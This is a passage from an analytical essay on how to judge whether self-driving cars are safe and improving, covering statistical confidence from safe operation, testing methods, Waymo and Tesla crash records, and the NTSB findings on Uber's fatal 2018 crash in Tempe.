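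Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use it more modestly, to calculate the chance that a system will get through a limited further period without a mishap. Engineers supply one input to the calculation, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.

Suppose engineers are 67% confident that a system has no fault, and it has driven for a month without a mishap. In the worst case, a faulty system has a 45% chance of getting through each month. Out of 100 such projects, 67 have no fault, and about 15 of the other 33 survive the first month by luck. Eight of those 15 fail in the second month, which is about 10% of the 82 projects still running after the first. One month of safe driving therefore justifies 90% confidence in another safe month. If the engineers start out 80% confident that the system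 has no fault, it justifies 90% confidence in three more safe months.

Hardly anyone could be 80% sure that a self-driving car has no dangerous faults at all. Bishop and colleagues therefore consider a developer who is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, which is a negligible risk over a short trial. One test car drives 10,000 kilometres in its first month. If it has no mishap, three cars can drive for the second month, and nine for the third. If there is still no mishap, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, three times as many. Nine cars would take a little over four months to drive them. This ratio is an approximation that holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

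Adding vehicles too fast uses up this allowance. In another of their examples, five vehicles run in a restricted environment for two years, and then ten more join every month. When the expansion starts, the period for which the developer can be 95% confident of no mishap drops to ten months. If only three join each month for the first year of expansion, it never falls below 15 months.

The method limits total harm, whatever the relative risk. A car that kills people at twice the rate human drivers do has only about a 2% chance of killing someone in its first million miles. A small trial of such a car could therefore satisfy a regulator, but many successful small trials would not show that the car was improving. The calculation also stops at the first mishap. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, when one serious accident would be a strong warning, but a large fleet will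 eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

### What a new version inherits

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. If the developer updates its software, the old record counts in full only if the new version is at least as safe. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that the engineers' exact beliefs about the change matter.

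Assessors might believe only that cars built by the new method are usually safer than cars built by the old method. In that case, further evidence that the old car is safe can eventually lower their confidence in the new one, because an exceptionally safe old car was probably a lucky product of its method and there is no reason to expect the same luck twice. In one example, confidence in the new version starts to fall after the old one has completed about 500 million trips without a failure.

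Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the alternative *unconditional improvement*, a belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. An engineer could justify this belief after adding an independent emergency brake and changing nothing else in the car. The old version's record then always increases confidence in the new one, but only up to a limit. If there is a 90% chance that the change did no harm, even an unlimited record of safe driving by the old version cannot justify more than 90% confidence in the new one. To raise that to 95%, the new version itself would have to drive about 69 million miles without a death, the same distance that Zhao and colleagues calculated for a new car.

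The 90% should be based on experience with earlier fixes. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that fixing a bug sometimes introduces another and occasionally makes the whole system less reliable. They suggest limiting the confidence in a fix according to how often similar fixes have made a system less reliable. A developer with a long history of updates could count how many made the car worse. Waymo, for example, would count its school-bus release of August 2025.

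Experience also loses much of its value when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will drive there in summer with the same software. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving but only 9% in summer, so the engineers are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. But 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 such situations in summer. The calculation does not yet cover a software update made at the same time.

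### Testing with a human at the wheel

A developer who wants evidence before removing the human driver can start by counting crashes in supervised testing, but this measures the safety of the car and the human together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles and the human catches 99% of them. Together they crash once every ten million miles. If a better version makes half as many mistakes, but the human has come to trust it and catches only 98%, the crash rate stays the same. Zhao and colleagues think better software probably makes safety drivers less ready to take over.

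Disengagement counts are a weak proxy for safety because they count a takeover prompted by a driver's mild unease the same as one that prevented a death. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat them as a measure of safety, partly because this rewards companies for reducing the count rather than the danger. A company could lower its count by telling its drivers to be less cautious.

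A more informative method is to estimate what would have happened if the human had not taken over. Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, almost all of it with trained drivers. It counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, of which 18 really happened and 29 occurred only in simulations of what the car would have done without the takeover. This comes much closer to measuring the software's own safety, but most of the total depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, and that any reconstruction of what would have happened without it depends on the model used.

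In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, a person drives while the software processes the same scene and records what it would have done. The developer can test perception and prediction directly, for example by comparing where the software predicted a cyclist would go with where the cyclist went. Driving can't be tested in the same way. If the software would have pulled out at a junction where the human waited, the developer can't tell from the recording whether the approaching driver would have braked. Silent running therefore measures a stand-in for safety, and it is least informative when the software would have acted differently from the human.

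The records also have to distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by braking needlessly and two by missing a danger. If the log records only the total number of errors, an assessor has to guess how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even a deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

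### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can also test their software on reconstructions of past fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues did this with Waymo's software in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and obtained records for 92. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing what the reconstructions were for. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one of the original drivers with the software that Waymo's commercial service was using at the time. They excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, motorway ramps, places where the road had changed, and any role that a car could not take, which left 72 crashes with 91 roles for the software to take.

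In 52 of these roles, the original driver had started the trouble, for example by running a red light. Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes by not making the original driver's mistake. In the other 39, the driver was responding to someone else's mistake, and the software avoided 32 of the crashes. It prevented 20 of those through ordinary caution, such as slowing down early, and 12 by emergency braking or steering. In the remaining seven, another vehicle hit the car from behind three times, and the software failed to avoid a collision at an intersection four times.

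Scanlon and colleagues compared how Waymo's software and a model of a sober human driver who never looks away from the danger handled the 16 emergencies. The model avoided ten of the 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 12 and reduced the risk by 93%. A difference of two collisions is too small to show with much confidence that the software is better, but the standard was demanding, since no real driver is always attentive. The model also started each emergency at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefited from the software's earlier caution.

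Of these methods, this one comes closest to measuring deaths prevented. But it does not measure relative risk, because it includes only crashes that human drivers had. A car could avoid 90% of those and still cause deaths that a person would not, perhaps by driving into the back half of a bus. If it caused one such death every 100 million miles, its relative risk would be about 1.02. The set can also show little further improvement, because only four avoidable collisions remain. It would be more useful for checking that a new version can still handle the other 84.

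### Forecasts from data and computing power

Recent studies have found more regular trends. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) trained models of different sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law of the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase reduced the error by about the same proportion. As computing power grows, the optimal model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the optimal amount of data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained on a public Waymo dataset, where larger models did better within a certain range if there was enough data.

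A developer can use a scaling law fitted to small models to forecast how well a large one will do, then train the large one and check. But the forecast covers prediction and planning scores, which are stand-ins for safety. A large model can predict ordinary traffic more accurately on average than a small one and still fail to predict that a child will run out from behind a van.

These results also weaken the argument for early deployment. If much of the improvement comes from computing power, a developer can get it while keeping a human in the driver's seat. At 25 miles an hour, 500,000 hours of driving is 12.5 million miles, or about two years of testing at Waymo's 2019 pace.

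### Easy faults and lost abilities

A steep early improvement may come mostly from removing common faults. Suppose a car has ten faults that each cause one crash per million miles and 1,000 that each cause one per billion. Together they cause 11 crashes per million miles. If engineers fix each fault perfectly after its first crash, they will probably remove the ten common ones within about three million miles, cutting the crash rate by 91%. The next 100 million miles will expose only about 95 of the rare faults, so the remaining crash rate will fall by less than 10%. A forecast that extended the early trend would have predicted a much larger fall, and there is no reason to expect the rare faults to be less deadly than the common ones.

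Fixes can also undo earlier gains. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numerical weights, so training it to handle a new situation can change its behaviour in an old one. Researchers call the extreme form *catastrophic forgetting*. Adding new examples to the old training data, as Waymo does, should reduce the problem but cannot guarantee that every old ability survives. In the example above, an update that brought back one of the ten common faults would double the crash rate. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its risk go up and down with no lasting fall.

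A new version can fail fewer test scenarios overall but still fail some that the old version passed. If the old version failed 50 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 45, the new version may have fixed five failures, or it may have fixed 25 and introduced 20. Developers should therefore compare versions scenario by scenario and explain each new failure, even if the total has improved.

### A forecast that can fail

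A developer can turn an assumed improvement into a projected one by publishing a forecast, and its planned response if the forecast is wrong, before the driving begins. The forecast has to specify the type of crash, the roads, the number of miles and the human crash rate used for comparison. The developer also needs a forecast for a fleet that has stopped improving, because a result that is equally likely without improvement is not evidence of improvement.

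The pilot fleet with 100 crashes in its first ten million miles could publish these figures for the next 30 million:

| Crashes expected | Forecast | If improvement stops | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 million miles | 62 | 70 | 40 |
| Second 10 million | 53 | 70 | 40 |
| Third 10 million | 48 | 70 | 40 |
| Total | 163 | 210 | 120 |

The first ten million miles are too few to test the forecast, because a difference of eight crashes could easily be luck. The developer could instead set a limit of 185 crashes over all 30 million miles. A fleet that follows the forecast has about a 95% chance of staying within that limit, and one that has stopped improving has about a 5% chance. If crashes vary as much as Waymo's disengagements did, a fleet that has stopped improving would have about a one in eight chance of staying within the limit, so the developer should estimate this variation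 before setting it.

The limit also works as a stopping rule. The developer takes the fleet off the road after the 186th crash, however many miles remain. In ordinary traffic, about one reported crash in 175 is fatal, so if the fleet's crashes were equally severe, the trial would cause at most about one death on average. Deaths need a separate rule in case the fleet's crashes are more severe. The developer could suspend driving after the first death until investigators have explained it, and end the trial after a second. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have only about a 4% chance of killing two people in 30 million miles.

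Each new version needs its own check, because a bad update could do a lot of harm before the total reached 186. The developer could run each version in a small part of the fleet for its first two million miles, where about 14 crashes would be normal at the starting rate, and withdraw it if it had 22. A version no worse than the last would have a 3% chance of being withdrawn by mistake, while one twice as dangerous would have nearly a 90% chance of being caught. The developer would have to lower the limit as the fleet improved.

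Before a new version goes on the road, an independent laboratory could test it in scenarios that the developer has never seen. The laboratory would have to keep the scenarios secret and replace them regularly, because a developer who knew them could train the software specifically for them. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for scenario tests to have clear stopping rules, estimates of the remaining risk and evidence that the simulator is realistic. The laboratory could check the simulator by replaying real trips in it and seeing whether the simulated car behaves as the real one did.

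A developer could keep safety drivers in the cars for the whole trial and use simulation to count the contacts they prevented. Waymo's 2019 record had nearly eight contacts per million miles, real and simulated combined, close to the pilot fleet's seven crashes. At Waymo's pace that year, 30 million miles would take about five years, so the developer would have to choose between putting the public at risk, waiting, and paying for a larger supervised fleet.

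A forecast of improvement can be correct even if the cars did not need driverless miles to improve. To check whether they did, the developer can train the next version twice with the same computing power, once on all the data and once without the data from driverless trips, and run both through the secret scenarios. If the two do equally well, the driverless miles did not make the car any safer on that test, and the developer has no safety reason to keep worse-than-human cars on the road.

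## What the crash records of deployed fleets show

Crash records can show how dangerous a fleet has been so far and, with enough driving, whether it is becoming safer. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required American robotaxi companies to report their crashes. The order does not require them to report mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that publish it. Waymo publishes its mileage by city. Tesla has begun to release some figures, and most other companies release little or nothing.

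### Waymo's level of safety

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average local drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
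|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously hurt or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges allow for random variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the figures for human drivers, which could matter more. For example, the human figure for injuries includes an estimate of crashes not reported to police. Without that estimate, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

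The difference is greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. The smallest reduction, 48%, is in rear-end collisions, where the other driver usually runs into the Waymo car.

Newer safety equipment seems to explain very little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, many of whom have older cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

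Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked Waymo's record by another method for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these because the event happened off public roads, wasn't really a crash, or occurred while a person was driving. They then read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Only 159 incidents met this test, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

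Waymo's cars had driven 50 million miles in that time, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60 to 75%. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues probably counted too many of Waymo's crashes rather than too few, because they included the doubtful cases. Police involvement appears in the federal records for only 42% of those.

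Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. Part of this reduction comes from nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes being empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, in any vehicle or on foot. It adds that crashes setting off an airbag, which can happen even in an empty car, have fallen by about as much as injuries.

Estimates of human drivers' crash rates depend heavily on who calculates them. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found about 1.3. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes that the police recorded, and they cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars come out safer in both comparisons, by 90% in the first and 76% in the second.

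### Whether Waymo has become safer

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers without improving. Teoh and colleagues publish Waymo's crashes by year, which is the most direct public evidence on whether it has improved:

| Year | Driverless miles | Police-reportable crashes | Per million miles | Human drivers | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.33 million | 1 | 3.05 | 4.42 | 0 |
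| 2022 | 0.52 million | 0 | 0 | 3.81 | 0 |
| 2023 | 9.1 million | 16 | 1.75 | 4.09 | 6 |
| 2024 | 40.0 million | 47 | 1.18 | 4.02 | 8 |

Waymo drove too little in the first two years for their crash rates to be useful. Between 2023 and 2024 its crash rate fell by a third, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco, but the 95% range runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The injury crash rate fell more steeply, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance of so large a share of the injury crashes happening in 2023 would be only about 3%. This is the best evidence of improvement in Waymo's record, although it is based on 14 crashes.

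Waymo's own, broader count of injuries doesn't confirm a large improvement. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles, a total they reached in 2023. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports a 79% reduction after 56.7 million miles. Seven-eighths of those miles came after the first figure, so a large improvement would have shown up in the total. The reduction was still 80% after nearly 100 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025), and has since risen to 82%. A change from 79% to 82% would mean that relative risk fell from 0.21 to 0.18, which would be worthwhile, but chance or a revised benchmark could also produce that change.

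Subtracting Waymo's totals for December 2025 from those for June 2026 separates the latest driving from the rest. This is possible for the four cities that appear in both:

| Four cities | To December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 | 54 |
| Relative risk, injuries | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Airbag crashes | 48 | 30 |
| Relative risk, airbags | 0.17 | 0.22 |
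| Serious or fatal crashes | 3 | 0 |

Waymo's cars had 18% fewer injury crashes per mile in 2026 than before, but the human rate for the places where they drove fell by almost as much, so their risk relative to human drivers hardly changed. Their rate of airbag crashes rose slightly relative to the human rate. They had three serious crashes before 2026 and none in 2026, when human drivers would have had about 18 over the same distance. But three is so few that, even with no improvement, the chance of all of them falling in the earlier period was better than one in four. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report, so the 2026 count may rise.

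The cars may have improved in a way the overall figure doesn't show. Relative risk for injuries was lower in 2026 in each of the four cities, but Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Los Angeles, where its advantage over human drivers is smallest. If every city had kept its earlier relative risk, the cars would have had about 61 injury crashes in those six months instead of 54. This 11% reduction could easily be due to chance.

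Waymo does not publish crash rates by software version. It says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make each comparison less certain, though it expects to study shorter periods as the mileage grows. The reason is sound, but without those rates outsiders cannot tell whether any particular update made the cars safer.

Total crashes may also be the wrong measure of further improvement. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of its 64 crashes. If Waymo eliminated all ten, its crash rate would fall by 16%. Any further reduction would depend on how well its cars could avoid other people's mistakes. The rate of crashes that the cars mainly caused would be much more sensitive to better software, but at ten crashes in 50 million miles, a trend would take a long time to appear.

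Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands. That is an achievement, because each new district brings situations that are new to the software, and better software may have kept relative risk from rising. But it doesn't show that safety has improved. Data covering more companies are no more conclusive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides publicly reported incidents by the 23.4 million miles that all companies drove autonomously in California between December 2020 and November 2024. Incidents per mile fell slightly, but a fall of that size could easily have happened by chance, and the count includes some incidents outside California.

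### Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimates that the cars had covered 800,000 paid miles by mid-January 2026. They had crashed 14 times by then, or about once every 57,000 miles.

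EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares the robotaxis with three estimates of the human crash rate. Tesla's own estimate is that human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which means the robotaxis crash four times as often. Allowing for unreported crashes raises the human rate to one every 200,000 miles, and the robotaxis then crash 3.5 times as often. Compared with a federal figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, they crash more than eight times as often.

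The highest multiple is the least reliable. It leaves out human crashes that were not reported to police, but includes a robotaxi backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph (Fortune, 2026). It also counts each human crash once, however many vehicles were involved. Counting vehicles instead raises the human rate for 2022 from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles, which alone lowers the multiple to about five.

Tesla's mileage is uncertain too. Electrek estimated that the robotaxis had a relative risk of 3.6 up to November 2025, assuming they had driven 500,000 miles. Fortune puts the distance at about 700,000 miles, which would reduce the estimate to 2.6.

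The quiet October and November that encouraged Electrek did not last. The next federal data added five crashes from December and January.

Each of the 14 cars had a monitor to prevent crashes. Electrek points out that there are no data on how often the monitors succeeded, so the software's own crash rate could have been much higher than the recorded rate. But the software wasn't always driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote worker had taken over in two of the crashes. One drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of the crashes as confidential, and they became public only in May 2026.

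### Tesla's robotaxis without them

Tesla started removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that federal records up to the end of September list 24 driverless crashes and 19 with monitors. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of the 24 driverless crashes put someone in hospital.

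Tesla's driverless fleet grew very quickly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports its mileage by late July, and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that it reached a million by 3 September. By the end of September it had driven nearly two million, according to figures from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla. The fleet therefore had about 18 crashes in its first million miles and only about six in the nearly one million that followed, although Motorhead concludes that crashes rose faster than mileage.

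If the crash rate had been constant, the chance of a split that uneven would have been about 2%. The difference could reflect real improvement, but the second million miles cover less than a month, Tesla was adding cities, and late reports may raise the September count. An apparent improvement the previous autumn did not last, so projecting this trend forward would be unwise.

It is also unclear whether the driverless cars are worse than human drivers. They had about 12 reported crashes per million miles. If a human driver would have reported all of these to the police, the cars crashed about three times as often as the human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study. If a human driver would have reported only 22%, the proportion among the earlier incidents from all companies, the cars crashed about a third less often than the human drivers.

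The right proportion is probably somewhere in between. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so Tesla's reports should include fewer trivial contacts than earlier reports. But AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives a median speed before impact of 1 mph across all 43 reports, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. In one crash, a pickup truck ran into the back of a stationary Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. In another, a Cybercab drove over a raised concrete edge in a car park, crossed the pavement and dropped off the kerb with a passenger inside.

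Tesla has answered its critics by publishing its own totals. In July its head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents", although the federal reports list nine driverless crashes by the end of that month. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes a safety report that Tesla released in October. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and about 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

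The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact, so it excludes a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, sending someone to hospital. Waymo counts such crashes against itself. The absence of airbag crashes is better evidence. If Tesla's estimate of the human rate is fair, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have less than a 2% chance of driving this far without one. The absence of pedestrian collisions is very weak evidence, since most human drivers would also cover that distance without hitting a pedestrian.

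The injury rate from Teoh and colleagues' study gives a less favourable comparison. Human drivers in Austin have about 1.4 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's fleet had one such crash in the nearly two million miles it drove to the end of September, where human drivers would have had about three. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of having one or none over that distance.

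Tesla's safety report also excludes miles with monitors and miles in Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a test driver. Those test cars had four crashes in September, two of them with injuries and another at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and Tesla has kept its descriptions of all four confidential. On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed ten million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether that total included supervised driving. Dividing the crashes by ten million would make the driverless cars look much safer than the evidence supports.

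### What crash rates leave out

Deaths are still too rare to compare. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in about one over Waymo's first 50 million. Waymo's cars were involved in none, which could easily be luck. Over the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026, human drivers would have been involved in about six. Waymo counts only three crashes in which anyone was seriously hurt or killed, so at most three were fatal. That is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo would need about four more years at its pace in the first half of 2026 to reach the billion miles that Koopman thinks necessary.

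Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. It argues that its cars should prevent many deaths because they don't speed, drink or get distracted, and it points to its replays of fatal crashes in Chandler. These are reasons to expect fewer deaths from familiar causes, but they are little evidence about deaths that only a computer would cause.

The records also come from fairly favourable places. Waymo's cities have almost no snow, and its comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few miles on motorways. The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). They do face some harder conditions, such as darkness. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 41% of Waymo's happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. The Institute's president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s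 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems right, because the record is good evidence about the places where Waymo operates but can't show how the same software would handle a motorway in heavy snow.

Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody aboard, which can make them look safer per mile than they are per journey. If half of a robotaxi's miles were empty, a relative risk of 0.18 per mile would become 0.36 per mile with a passenger. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% before they caused a net rise in crashes. By its own figures, the margin is wider, because crashes would rise only if each mile of human driving that the cars replaced led to more than five miles of robotaxi driving.

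Crash rates also leave out failures that cause no collision, such as passing a stopped school bus, blocking a fire engine or driving into floodwater. Waymo notes that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a car that has stopped unexpectedly in the road, but the figures don't measure the delay to traffic behind it.

Waymo has responded to such failures mainly with recalls. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) mentions a 2025 recall of more than 1,200 cars whose software could make them run into gates and chains. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is looking into complaints of Tesla robotaxis speeding near schools, although none of the incidents led to a collision or an injury.

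A low crash rate makes these failures easier to tolerate but doesn't excuse them. Waymo's safety review missed the school-bus fault, so the public record of near misses and traffic violations remains a useful check on that review.

### Two routes to driverless service

Waymo and Tesla prepared very differently before removing the human driver. EVXL reports that Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its commercial driverless permit there, whereas Tesla has recorded 562 since 2016. Waymo's driverless service also grew slowly at first. It covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and didn't reach a million miles until early 2023. Tesla reached its first million driverless miles in just over seven months.

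The California figures understate Tesla's preparation, because its robotaxis run a modified version of the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. Those customers supervise the software over far greater distances than any test programme could cover, but they are not trained safety drivers, and their supervision often fails. Motorhead counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which the assistance was active and an airbag went off. Some of these would have happened anyway, and without comparable mileage nobody can say whether the software made them more or less likely, but a company that learns this way cannot treat its testing as harmless.

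Waymo's testing seems to have been fairly safe. An earlier study by Teoh and Kidd estimated that the crash rate of Google's test cars was 64% below that of human drivers. The software alone was probably much less safe than that. In 2019, for instance, Waymo's simulations indicated that safety drivers had prevented more contacts than actually happened. Human supervision prevented much of the harm the immature software could have caused, while still letting Waymo learn from the software's mistakes.

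Waymo's driverless cars caused little, if any, more harm than human drivers would have, even at first. Waymo (2023) reports two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles, compared with about four expected for human drivers. Two crashes are too few to prove that the cars were already safer. But even at the top of the 95% range, about seven crashes per million miles, the fleet would have had only three more than human drivers over that distance. By the end of 2023, after ten million miles, it had had 17 such crashes, compared with about 40 expected for human drivers. If the driverless cars were ever more dangerous than human drivers, it was only for a short period when the fleet was very small.

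Tesla comes closer to the kind of deployment that the argument describes. When it began to remove its monitors, its cars had a worse public record than human drivers on most comparisons, even with the monitors' help. Yet Tesla says that its cars are already safer, not that it is accepting extra crashes now to prevent more later. It may have had unpublished data on takeovers that supported this claim in January 2026, but outsiders cannot check. If the claim was true, the fleet had no early losses to make up for. Otherwise, the fleet may yet be the first to start out more dangerous than human drivers and become safer than them, but the published figures cannot establish that it started out more dangerous or that it has become safer.

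No fleet with a usable public record is known to have entered driverless service while its developer believed it was less safe than human drivers, and later to have become safer than them. Waymo defends early deployment by citing RAND's finding, but that finding is about cars that are already marginally safer than human drivers, not cars that are more dangerous at first. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped driverless service in October 2023, soon after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, so its record can't show whether later gains would have made up for early harm.

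Waymo reached a relative risk of about 0.2 without first running a dangerous driverless fleet, which refutes the claim that early harm is necessary. A bolder company that accepted some harm might still have had a safe service years before Waymo did. But no fleet has demonstrated this, so anyone who argues for it has to rely on a model or a guess.

Examples may be lacking partly because companies don't have to publish the figures that would reveal them. Cruise's driverless cars had 38 police-reportable crashes in 2023, more than twice as many as Waymo's, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox because they had no mileage for either. They recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its miles by month and place, separating supervised from driverless miles. Anyone could then see how dangerous a fleet was when its safety drivers left, and whether it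 had become safer since.

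## What investigations of early deaths and injuries show

Investigations of individual crashes are better evidence than crash rates of whether early harm leads to safer cars. They record what the company knew before the crash, what it changed afterwards and sometimes whether the change worked, while crash rates measure only how often a fleet does harm.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel, so this was supervised testing and not driverless use. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software registered as the car approached her at about 44 mph:

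| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, standing still or moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still and then moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
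| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual stop |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

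Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the danger, or the safety driver time to take over. After that, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked as hard as Uber's limit allowed as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph.

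Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The standard braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

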